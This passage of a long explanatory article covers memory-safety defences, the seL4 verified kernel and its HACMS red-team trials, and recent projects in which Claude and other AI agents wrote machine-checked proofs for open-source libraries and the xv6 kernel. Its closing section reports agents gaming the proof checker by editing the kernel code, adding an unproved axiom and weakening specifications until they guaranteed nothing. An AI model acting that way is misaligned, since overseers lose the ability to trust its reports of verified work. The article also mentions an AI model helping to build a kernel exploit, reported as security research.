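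How many tries an attacker gets depends on what happens after a mismatch. In synchronous mode, the processor stops the program before the wrong access takes effect, so a failed try ends the attack unless the program restarts. A web server that replaces crashed processes automatically may allow dozens of tries a minute. If each new process is a copy of the same parent, it also inherits the parent's tags, and an attacker who can choose a pointer's tag needs at most 16 tries. On a phone, a mismatch in the kernel restarts the device, which the owner may notice. MTE also has a faster asynchronous mode that reports a mismatch slightly later, when the attacker may already have done damage.

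Memory tagging is more likely to catch an overflow that runs straight into the next block, because an allocator can give neighbouring blocks different tags. But some bugs let an attacker jump over the neighbouring blocks. *PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon, 2026) describes one in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, that let an attacker choose how far beyond a buffer to write. AddressSanitizer can miss such a write, random tags would let it through 1 time in 16, and CHERI would always stop it.

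Memory tagging requires much less work from programmers than CHERI because pointers stay the same size. In the database tests, it slowed programs by about 10 percent on a commercially available server. Software that already uses the spare bits in its pointers may still need changes.

### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple introduced the most ambitious use of tagging in September 2025, with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the company found weaknesses in the original MTE and worked with Arm on an improved version. The original did not check out-of-bounds accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. The new version blocks such an access from a tagged region unless it has that region's tag.

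Memory Integrity Enforcement combines these tags with allocators that keep different types of object in separate areas of memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to replace a freed object with one of a different type. The allocators can only separate whole pages, which are 16 kilobytes on an iPhone, so Apple uses tags to tell apart the smaller objects within each area. The checks are always synchronous and cover the kernel and more than 70 other processes, and developers can turn them on for their own apps. Apple describes tags only on memory that comes from an allocator. A system of that kind would not have caught FreeBSD's overflow, which was on the stack.

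Tags protect memory only while they are secret, because an attacker who learns a tag no longer has to guess it. Modern processors save time by running instructions before they know whether they will need them, and the effects on timing can reveal secrets, including tags. Apple cites published attacks, StickyTags and TikTag, that used these effects to get around MTE on Google's Pixel phones. Apple says it designed its own chips so that tags cannot affect this early execution, and that it often reseeds the generator that picks the tags.

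Apple's in-house attackers spent five years testing the system. They tried to rebuild real exploit chains from earlier spyware and could not get any to work, even after substituting new bugs. This is good evidence that older attacks fail, but Apple was judging its own product, and the testing ended before Mythos Preview existed.

In May 2026 Calif, the security company that helped find PHP2Shell, announced a working attack on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and the kernel protections turned on. The attack chained two vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user root access. It changed the kernel's data without making the kernel run the attacker's code. One of the researchers found the bugs on April 25, and the team had a working exploit on May 1. Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and write the exploit. Calif writes that the model quickly found the bugs, which were of familiar kinds, but that getting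 past a new defence still took human experts. The company withheld the technical details until Apple could fix the problem.

The attacker in Calif's demonstration could already run programs on the Mac. A remote attacker targeting an iPhone would first need to break into an app, often one with the same protections. Even so, Apple's design took five years, and a small team with an AI model got around one part of it in less than a week. Tagging is an obstacle because an attacker cannot improve the odds of a random guess by working harder. But AI can help find a leaked tag, or a bug that corrupts memory without breaking the tag rules.

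These protections work only on new hardware. Google offers MTE on Android to people who opt in to its programme for high-risk users, and x86 processors are due to get a similar feature called ChkTag. Wallach asks what to do about older computers, which lack these features and will stay in use for years.

### Fil-C

Fil-C, by the programmer Filip Pizlo, is a compiler for C and C++ that needs no special hardware. It adds a check to every operation that might be unsafe. Fil-C's *InvisiCaps* describes how each pointer has a visible part, the address, and a hidden part that leads to the limits of its object. The program can change the address to any value but cannot alter the hidden part.

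Suppose `buf` in the C function `handle` starts at address 1,000. Fil-C records its lower limit as 1,000 and its upper limit as 1,064. A 200-byte copy would run to address 1,199, so the check fails and the program panics.

Pointers that a program stores in memory are harder to protect, because an attacker may be able to overwrite them. Fil-C keeps their hidden parts in a separate block that no C pointer can reach. If an attacker changes the address in a stored pointer to an image, the pointer can still reach only that image. When a program tries to use a number as a pointer, Fil-C either applies the limits of the last pointer stored in the same place or, if it has no limits to apply, panics on any access.

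When a program frees an object, Fil-C sets the object's upper limit equal to its lower limit, so every later access through any pointer to it fails. A garbage collector reuses the memory only after all the pointers to it are gone. This prevents the attack in which the attacker's text replaces a freed object.

Fil-C keeps pointers at their usual size, so many programs compile without changes. The Fil-C project lists the Python interpreter, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the text editor Emacs among the programs that work with it. The project released version 0.681 in July 2026. Alden reports in *Fil-C* (2025) that Pizlo used the compiler to build nearly all the ordinary programs of a Linux system, although some of the more complex ones needed changes.

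Fil-C's main drawback is that it slows programs down. Programs compiled with early versions ran 200 times slower than normal C, and Pizlo now puts the slowdown at about four times in bad cases. Alden used the Bash shell compiled with Fil-C and noticed no difference, but Bash spends most of its time waiting for other programs. Objects that contain pointers also take up twice as much memory.

Anyone with a program's source code can use Fil-C today, but they must recompile the program and all its libraries, and cannot link it with Rust. Fil-C does not cover the kernel, so it would not have helped the FreeBSD server. Its runtime and the copy of the C library beneath it are built with an ordinary compiler and are part of the trusted computing base. Alden also warns that the project is young and has one active developer. A company could reasonably use it for an old program that reads untrusted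 files and has processor time to spare.

PTSan, from the company Aarno Labs, gives up some of this protection for speed. It puts a 16-bit object number in each pointer and uses that number to look up the object's limits in a table. Davis and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 57 percent on a demanding set of benchmarks and at most 44 percent on seven real programs, including PostgreSQL and OpenSSL, with almost no extra memory. But a program can have only about 65,000 objects at once, and a pointer to a freed object may work again if a new object at the same address gets the same number.

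Combining partial defences does not reliably produce a complete one. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) combined Checked C, which has programmers annotate pointers with their bounds, with allocators that guard against use after free. Where the protected C was slower than Rust, it took 1.5 to 4.5 times as long. Another combination crashed immediately because its two tools handled memory in conflicting ways.

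### Bounds checks in C++ libraries

C++ programmers can get some of this protection from the standard library. In ordinary C++, `v[i]` reads item `i` of a growable array without checking that the item exists. A hardened library checks first and stops the program if the item doesn't exist. Hardening works on any processor, and developers turn it on with a compiler setting. In 2025, the C++ committee voted to include a hardened library in the C++26 standard.

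Hardening protects only code that uses the library's own types. The C version of `handle` copies bytes through raw pointers, so hardening would not protect it until somebody rewrote it with an array type that records its length. A bounds check also does not detect a reference to an array that has since moved.

Bigger changes to the language have made less progress. One proposal, Safe C++, would add a borrow checker like Rust's, but programmers would have to rewrite code to benefit from it. The committee has favoured profiles, which are sets of rules, such as a ban on pointer arithmetic, that a compiler would enforce on mostly unchanged code. C++26 does not include profiles, so standard C++ still has no general defence against use after free.

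### Errors that still get through

| Error | CHERI | Memory tagging | Fil-C | Hardened C++ library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the next heap object | Stopped | Stopped if the tags differ | Stopped | Stopped for library types |
| Jump into a distant object | Stopped | Stopped 15 times in 16 | Stopped | Stopped for library types |
| Use of freed memory after reuse | Stopped if the system revokes old capabilities | Stopped 15 times in 16 | Stopped | Not stopped |
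| Overflow within one object | Stopped only with a stricter setting | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped for library types |
| Logic bug | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

An overflow within one object can be enough for an attack. Suppose a structure holds a user's name in a 16-byte field, followed immediately by the value `isAdmin`. A 17-byte name overwrites `isAdmin` without leaving the structure, so tagging and Fil-C both allow the write. CHERI compilers can limit a pointer to a single field, but this breaks programs that use a field's address to find the structure around it, as operating-system kernels often do. Apple says overflows within an object are extremely rare and few would lead to a complete attack.

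When any of these defences catches an error, the program usually crashes. As with a failed check in Rust, an attacker can keep triggering the error to shut a server down repeatedly. In a machine that controls a pump or a brake, a crash may be the attacker's goal. CHERIoT systems reduce this risk by dividing software into small compartments, so a fault in one need not stop the others. In other systems, somebody still has to find and fix the faulty line, though a crash report shows where to look.

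## seL4: a verified operating-system kernel before AI

CHERI, memory tagging and Fil-C stop a C program when it makes a memory error, whereas a proof can show before the program runs that it will not make one. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel written in C at the Australian research centre NICTA. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

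seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does only the jobs that need full control of the machine. It divides memory among programs, switches between them and passes messages. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, and a file server like FreeBSD's would too. That leaves about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The kernel controls access with capabilities, which are records of the objects each program may use and how. CHERI's capabilities apply a similar idea to individual pointers.

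### Refinement

The proof connects several descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does and the exact format of its arguments, but not how the kernel carries out the request. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The researchers generated it from a prototype in Haskell, a language that is easier to reason about than C, and then wrote the C code by hand for speed.

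A detailed version refines a more abstract one if it does only what the abstract one permits. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that picks which thread (task) runs next, is an example. Suppose threads T1 and T2 are ready to run, T1 has the higher priority, and T3 is waiting for a message. The processor runs the idle thread when there is no other work.

| Level | Rule for choosing | Permitted choices |
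|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any ready thread, or the idle thread | T1, T2, idle |
| Executable specification | Search the queues from the highest priority down, skipping threads that are not ready | T1 |
| C code | The same search, using arrays and pointers | T1 |

To prove refinement, the researchers define a relation *R* that holds when a detailed state and an abstract state describe the same situation. They then show that whenever *R* links a detailed state *s* to an abstract state *σ*, and the detailed kernel can move from *s* to *s′*, the abstract kernel can move from *σ* to some *σ′* that *R* links to *s′*. If *R* links the two kernels' starting states, the abstract kernel can therefore match the detailed kernel through any number of steps.

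If a programmer forgot the test that skips threads that are not ready, the C code could pick T3 while it was waiting but still at the front of a queue. The abstract kernel has no step that picks a waiting thread, so the proof would fail at that line.

About 80 percent of the effort of connecting the abstract and executable specifications went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every request. For example, the queues repeat information that the kernel also stores with each thread, so the researchers had to prove that the two copies always agree.

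The 2009 proof covered the C code but assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that removes most of the need for that assumption. It translates each C function and its compiled machine code into a common form, and automatic provers check that the two match. This worked at a moderate level of compiler optimisation, but the system calls measured were 15 to 38 percent slower than at the usual, higher level. At the usual level, the tool could match only 214 of 266 functions.

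### Why the kernel has no memory errors

A proof that the C code refines the specification also rules out memory errors. The abstract specification defines what each request may change. A write past the end of a buffer would change something else, so the C state would no longer match any state the specification permits. The researchers also had to prove that every pointer the kernel follows is valid. Their invariants require that kernel objects do not overlap and that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.

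Use-after-free bugs were harder to exclude. seL4 keeps a tree that records which capabilities derive from which others. Before it reuses a block of memory, it checks that the block's capability has no descendants in the tree, which takes a single pointer comparison. The proof shows that every object in use has a capability, and that any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own, so if there are no descendants, nothing in the block is in use. Another invariant ensures that references between objects can be traced in both directions, so no dangling pointers remain.

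seL4 therefore needs no garbage collector. The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, which is more than Rust promises, since Rust code can panic. These results hold whatever the programs running on seL4 do, because the researchers' model lets a program change anything it has access to, in any way.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel that follows its specification can still let one program read another's secrets if the specification allows it. Klein and colleagues therefore went on to prove two security properties of the specification itself.

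Integrity means that a program can change only what it has permission to change. The researchers describe the permissions in a policy and prove that a request to the kernel changes only what the policy allows. They also prove that, under a suitable policy, a program cannot gain more permissions.

Confidentiality is harder to define, because reading leaves no visible trace. The proof compares two imaginary runs. Suppose program Q holds a secret that is 0 in one run and 1 in the other, and has no permission to send anything to program P. If everything P can see matches at the start of both runs, it must still match after every step, because otherwise P could work out the secret.

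seL4's original scheduler did not guarantee this, because its choice of the next program could depend on what other programs were doing. The researchers changed it to give each partition, a group of programs isolated from the others, its turn in a fixed order. The system must also turn off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to keep asking their devices whether anything has happened.

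### What the proof cost

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype. Proving it correct took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, for a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines.

Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its first proof at $362 per line of code, and estimated that a team repeating the work on a new kernel would spend $127 per line. The integrity proof took only 7.4 person-months, because the researchers could prove integrity for the simpler abstract specification and then use refinement to extend the result to the C code. The confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of them spent removing choices that the specification had left open.

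The ratio of proof to code varies widely. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a paper about a military programme that used seL4, lists 9 lines of proof per line of code for a small virtual machine monitor, 35 for a cryptographic library and about 100 for a browser sandbox. It also cites a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. AI models that can write proofs could relieve this shortage.

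Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 bugs in seL4's C code before verification began in earnest, and verification exposed another 144. Many were simple mistakes. For example, the interrupt controller returns `0xFF` when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code checked for zero.

Every later change to the code can also require a change to the proof.

| Change to seL4 | Work to repair the proof |
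|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, about a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones, a day to design and write | Under a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use capabilities for replying to messages, under 5 percent of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change was small but broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. This makes verification a poor fit for code whose basic design keeps changing. But Klein and colleagues point out that verified code no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which make up much of the maintenance of ordinary software.

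### The HACMS trials

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested seL4 against professional hackers. Its aircraft project had a budget of US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. The researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

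A red team hired to attack the vehicles first spent six weeks with the original versions, with access to all the documentation and source code. Fisher and colleagues report that the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes another attack on an unprotected drone. The hackers got into the camera software over Wi-Fi, used a weakness in memory protection to reach the drone's encryption keys, and replaced them with their own. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team also reached the helicopter's flight-control computer.

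The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, largely in a new language that produces memory-safe C, and made it discard any message without valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in. This version did not yet use seL4, so its success is evidence for memory safety and careful message checking.

The researchers added seL4 to the quadcopter by August 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project page from seL4's developers. The kernel ran on a second computer that handled communication. It kept the verified code that talked to the ground station in a separate partition from Linux and an unverified camera application.

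This time the red team started with root access to the aircraft's Linux partition, which communicated with several hardware components, and could run any code there. After six weeks it had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted the vehicle's operation. It also attacked from the partition while the quadcopter was in the air, destroying the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. DARPA says the red team likewise failed against the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots on board. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference also failed to break into the quadcopter in August 2021, as Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list.

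These tests are demanding because the red team started with access that an attacker would normally have to gain first. But the rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, and the aim was to disrupt the aircraft, so the trials are weaker evidence about whether secrets can leak between partitions. They are also a weak basis for predicting how other systems would fare. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) repeats a DARPA estimate that formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 percent of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities, but doesn't explain how DARPA arrived at it.

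### Errors outside the proofs

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as its makers describe. They also leave out the handwritten assembly code, the management of the processor's caches and about 1,200 lines of C that run when the machine starts. The security proofs also assume that no device can write to memory directly, although many disk and network controllers can. In 2014 the proofs covered versions for single-core ARM processors but not the x86 version.

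Some of these assumptions have already failed in practice. One of the researchers' own circuit boards often produced spurious interrupts, including ones that the kernel had switched off, which their model treats as impossible. When the researchers checked the compiler's output, however, they found no real errors, only harmless differences between how the compiler handled C and how they had interpreted it.

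The confidentiality proof has a larger gap, because its model does not include time. Suppose Q reads a lot of memory when its secret is 1 and very little when it is 0. Q's reads push P's data out of the processor's cache, so P can discover the secret by timing its own reads. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that seL4 has leaks of this kind.

Such gaps have caused bugs in other verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications.

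An attacker could have used some of these bugs. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of the item it asked for. The server then carried out both and gave wrong answers to later requests. Two of the tool bugs were worse in principle, because they could make IronFleet's verifier accept an incorrect program.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although protocol bugs are common in similar unverified systems. Nearly all of the 16 bugs they did find came from a few hundred lines at the edges of each proof. They built a set of tests for those edges that detects 13 of the 16.

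Tests of compilers had a similar result. Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute INRIA, used Rocq to prove that his C compiler, CompCert, produces machine code that behaves as the C source requires. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 bugs found by testing compilers on randomly generated C programs. Every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

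CompCert's errors were in its front end, which was unverified at the time, and in its model of the processor. About six processor-years of later testing found no case where the development version of early 2011 generated wrong code, according to the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). The front end has since been verified.

### Attacks that nobody foresaw

Someone who patches bugs or adds mitigations has to anticipate what an attacker might do, and a more capable attacker will think of something else. Mythos Preview spread its attack on FreeBSD over six requests because one request had too little room. The proof of seL4's integrity shows that no single request, whatever its contents, can change protected memory. It therefore also covers attacks made of any number of requests, without anyone having to anticipate that trick. A more intelligent attacker may choose different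 requests, but the proof applies to every request it could send.

Even a modest specification can rule out attacks it doesn't describe. Suppose a proof shows that the software in a traffic-light controller never turns the lights green in two conflicting directions. An attacker who could run their own code in the controller could turn both lights green. The proof therefore rules out every way of injecting such code, including methods nobody has invented yet, provided the proof covers the software as it runs.

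One objection is that a capable attacker will look outside the proof's formal model. Klein and colleagues write that broken security proofs "litter the history of computer security". They give three reasons: the logic is wrong, the assumptions are unrealistic, or the property means less than people thought. A proof assistant rules out only faulty logic, and AI models can read the published assumptions and search for cases where they fail.

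Timing leaks are a bigger problem for seL4's confidentiality proof than for its integrity proof, because they can reveal an encryption key but cannot alter another program's memory. To violate integrity despite the proof, an attacker needs a hardware fault, a badly configured system or a mistake in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified startup and assembly code. People can review and test that much code thoroughly, and the startup code finishes before any of the attacker's programs can run. Hardware is harder to check, and a flaw in a processor design affects every machine that uses it.

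An attacker may also have no reason to attack the kernel. In the HACMS trials, the red team could destroy the camera application without leaving its partition. If that partition had held medical records, the team could have copied them while seL4 worked as proved.

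## Proofs written by AI for 123 open-source libraries

seL4 can stop a fault in one program from spreading to others, but it doesn't protect the code inside each program. Much of that code comes from open-source libraries that decode images, unpack archives and read text from strangers. At what seL4's proof cost, nobody was going to prove hundreds of such libraries correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported on October 22 that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 of them. The company's Frontier Red Team worked on the project with Theorem, a formal methods company.

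### From a fuzzing test to a theorem

All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, so each had at least one entry point, a short function that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. An entry point for the C function `handle` would look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    handle(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The test rests on an unwritten claim that no input should make the function crash. Anthropic and Theorem wrote this claim as a theorem: for every input smaller than 64 MiB (about 67 million bytes), the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 160 million digits.

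An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to hold and the program checks as it runs. Assertions can make the theorem much stronger. For example, if an entry point compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem also covers that equality.

The next step is to compile the entry point and the library into a program for RISC-V, the open processor design. Claude then writes a proof about the compiled instructions, and Rocq checks it. The loop that copies the message in `handle` might compile to this:

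```
loop:
    lbu  a3, 0(a1)      # load a byte of the message
    sb   a3, 0(a0)      # store it in the buffer
    addi a1, a1, 1      # move to the next byte of the message
    addi a0, a0, 1      # and to the next place in the buffer
    addi a2, a2, -1     # one fewer byte to copy
    bnez a2, loop       # repeat until none are left
```

A proof covers every possible length at once by using an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. If the buffer starts at address *b* and the message has *n* bytes to copy, then after *k* passes `a0` holds *b* + *k* and `a2` holds *n* − *k*, where *k* < *n*. The next store therefore goes to *b* + *k*. If an earlier check ensured that *n* ≤ 64, this address is at most *b* + 63, which is inside the buffer. The loop also ends, because `a2` falls by one on each pass.

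Without the check, the proof gets stuck at the `sb` instruction because Claude can't show that *b* + *k* is below *b* + 64. The failed step points to an input that breaks the program, such as a message with a stated length of 65. A proof can also get stuck because the invariant omits a true fact, so Claude still has to find out whether the bug is real. If it is, Claude patches the C code and continues with the newly compiled program.

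Attempting a proof is a good way to find bugs, even if nobody finishes it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but point out that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

### 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C

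Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title. That is an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a figure of a billion lines, which may include attempts that Claude abandoned.

One of the entry points is for cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format. This entry point involves 391 lines of C, and its proof is 630,000 lines long, or about 1,600 lines for each line of C. The ratio for seL4 was about 23.

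Most of the difference probably comes from code that the 391 lines leave out. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions. Even at five instructions per line, 391 lines of C would produce fewer than 2,000 instructions. The rest would be other code in the compiled program, such as the C library's startup and memory-allocation routines. The ratio of proof lines to instructions is about 33 to 1, much lower than the ratio of proof lines to lines of C.

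Machine code also needs longer proofs than C because each step has to account for registers and addresses that a C programmer never sees. AI agents have little reason to keep proofs short, since only Rocq has to read them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had agents prove an operating-system kernel correct, and found it useful to replace short commands, which make Rocq search for a proof, with long, explicit steps that it can check faster. A person would find such proofs tedious to write and nearly impossible to read.

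The length of the cJSON proof is still a sign of how much has changed. The formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a landmark result in algebra, took six years and about 150,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The cJSON proof is four times as long, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the whole project took a few weeks.

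### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not detected and prepared fixes for them. The bugs included logic errors as well as buffer overflows. One of the overflows, in the XML library libexpat, received the identifier CVE-2026-56132.

One bug appears only with an input of about 20 MB. A fuzzer is unlikely to find it, because fuzzing relies on trying very many inputs and so mostly uses short ones that run quickly. A proof by invariant applies the same reasoning to every pass through a loop, so the size of the input makes no difference.

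Anthropic also reports a test in which random testing missed five of seven planted bugs. Seven is a small sample, and the score depends on how well hidden the bugs were. A proof's advantage over random testing doesn't depend on the sample, because if any input within the limits triggers a crash, the theorem is false, and Rocq will not accept a proof of it unless something in the trusted computing base is wrong.

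The 239 entry points are a small part of OSS-Fuzz, equal to about 3 percent of the roughly 7,000 on which Anthropic tested its models in the spring. They also include only the successful proofs. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, and specifications for targets it could not prove.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems apply to a model of a single-threaded program that runs on Linux, on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory. The program is statically linked, meaning it contains its own copy of every library function it uses. The table gives invented examples of faults that such a theorem does not rule out.

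| Outside the theorem | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Functions that the entry point never calls | An overflow in the code that writes files, when the test only reads them |
| Several threads | Two threads free the same object |
| Other processors and other C libraries | A faulty memory-copying routine in the x86 version |
| Inputs of 64 MiB or more | A counter that wraps round after 4 GB |
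| The correctness of the output | A parser that reads 10 as 100 |
| How an application uses the library | A program that passes the library a pointer to freed memory |

The restriction to RISC-V matters most in practice. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically, so that many programs share one copy of the standard C library, glibc. Hardly anyone runs the exact programs that Claude proved correct, so almost everyone benefits only indirectly. The proof required fixing every crash that the C source could cause in the RISC-V version, and most of those bugs would also be in the x86 version. But a mistake whose result C leaves undefined can be harmless in one compiled version and dangerous in another.

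Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A headline about 123 verified libraries could mislead readers in this way, because the proofs show only that 239 entry points to those libraries cannot crash on one kind of machine.

Two smaller experiments went further and tried to prove that a program's output is correct. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, has no such description to copy, so this one had to be checked by testing. The new interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million random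 programs, and the other 850 or so were known edge cases. Describing what a program should do is harder when there is no standard or older program to compare the description with, as with the messaging app Signal.

### Why prove machine code instead of C

A proof about C source code assumes that the compiler is correct, but compilers built on LLVM sometimes produce wrong instructions. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies how this affects systems that issue a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. Such a proof covers the machine code that ran, so if the compiler made a mistake, the proof is valid but does not apply to the program the programmer wrote. The researchers gave an AI agent up to four hours for each of a set of known LLVM bugs to write a valid Rust program that the compiler would miscompile because of the bug. They kept only the bugs for which running the program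 confirmed the error.

One answer, described by zkSecurity, is to verify the C source and then compile it with CompCert, a verified compiler. This keeps the proof shorter but limits developers to one compiler. The seL4 developers instead checked the output of an ordinary compiler, which only partly worked at the usual optimisation level.

Claude's proofs start from the bytes of the finished program. If the compiler made a mistake, those bytes contain it, and the proof either fails or shows that the mistake is harmless. The trusted computing base therefore doesn't include the compiler, assembler or linker. It doesn't include the C library either, because a statically linked program contains the library code it uses.

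The last point matters because bugs tend to be in the support code that a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every Lean program relies on. The proof covered the zlib code and assumed the runtime was correct. A proof about the whole compiled program would have had to account for the overflow.

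Anyone relying on the proofs still has to trust Rocq's checker, the theorem and the model of the machine. A mistake in the model can undermine every proof that uses it, but checking the model is worth the effort because all 239 entry points share it.

### Zellic and V12's proof for x86

A week after Anthropic's announcement, Zellic, which audited Ubuntu's Rust tools, and its partner V12 published a proof for 64-bit x86, the kind of processor found in most servers (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover a complete run of a Linux program with glibc on this kind of processor. The project began in mid-September and uses Lean instead of Rocq.

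x86 has a much more complicated set of instructions than RISC-V, and glibc adds to the difficulty. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc tends to run about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used. It also chooses routines to suit the processor. Its startup code calls `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, `strcmp` has 14 instructions and 4 branches. The version that glibc chose for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

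Zellic and V12 have so far proved much less than Anthropic and Theorem. They announced proofs of some statements about a few programs, including one meaningful security property, and they call the release a research preview. The theorem assumes one specific processor model, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's startup, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs. If the two approaches can be combined, the proofs would apply to software much closer to what people run, but still not to programs that use shared libraries or multiple threads.

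### A whole kernel in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project at MIT covers several things that the library proofs leave out. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's report. The two researchers used Claude Code to verify the machine code of xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, and the proof covers threads, interrupts, the file system and sudden power failures. It also covers the startup and assembly code that seL4's proof left out.

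The theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. Any memory error in the kernel that could change the output would make the theorem false. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anything will appear, and unlike seL4's confidentiality proof, it doesn't show that one program cannot obtain another's secrets.

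The proof exposed 10 bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. A proof about the C code would have missed one of them. A RISC-V processor may keep a copy of instructions it has read and keep using it after the memory changes. When xv6 loaded a new program into memory that an earlier one had used, it did not make the processor discard the old copy, so the processor could run instructions from the earlier program. The kernel lacked one machine instruction, but no line of its C code was wrong. The problem never appears in the emulator developers usually use to test xv6.

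The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. Even if both researchers worked on it full-time, they spent little more than half a person-year, compared with 20 for seL4's first proof. They had some help that seL4's makers lacked, including a ready-made logic for reasoning about concurrent programs and an official model of the processor. The subscription price understates the computing involved. The agents produced 235 million tokens of output and read 2.5 billion tokens of new input, which would cost about $29,000 at Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2, before counting 172 billion tokens of input that the system stored and reused.

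Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes another project on working code, with AI-assisted proofs in Rocq about the C++ software behind the Monad blockchain. The developers first modelled a rule about account balances and found a design bug within weeks, before anyone had written the code. They later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

### How agents can go wrong under a strict checker

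Rocq rejects invalid proofs, but an agent can get a proof accepted by changing the code, the specification or the assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify a function that contained a bug. The agent did not notice the bug, and to get past the difficulty it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Early in the project, agents also rewrote specifications to make the proofs easier, sometimes so much that the specifications no longer guaranteed anything. The researchers then kept specifications and proofs in separate files and had Rocq list every axiom on which the final theorem depends.

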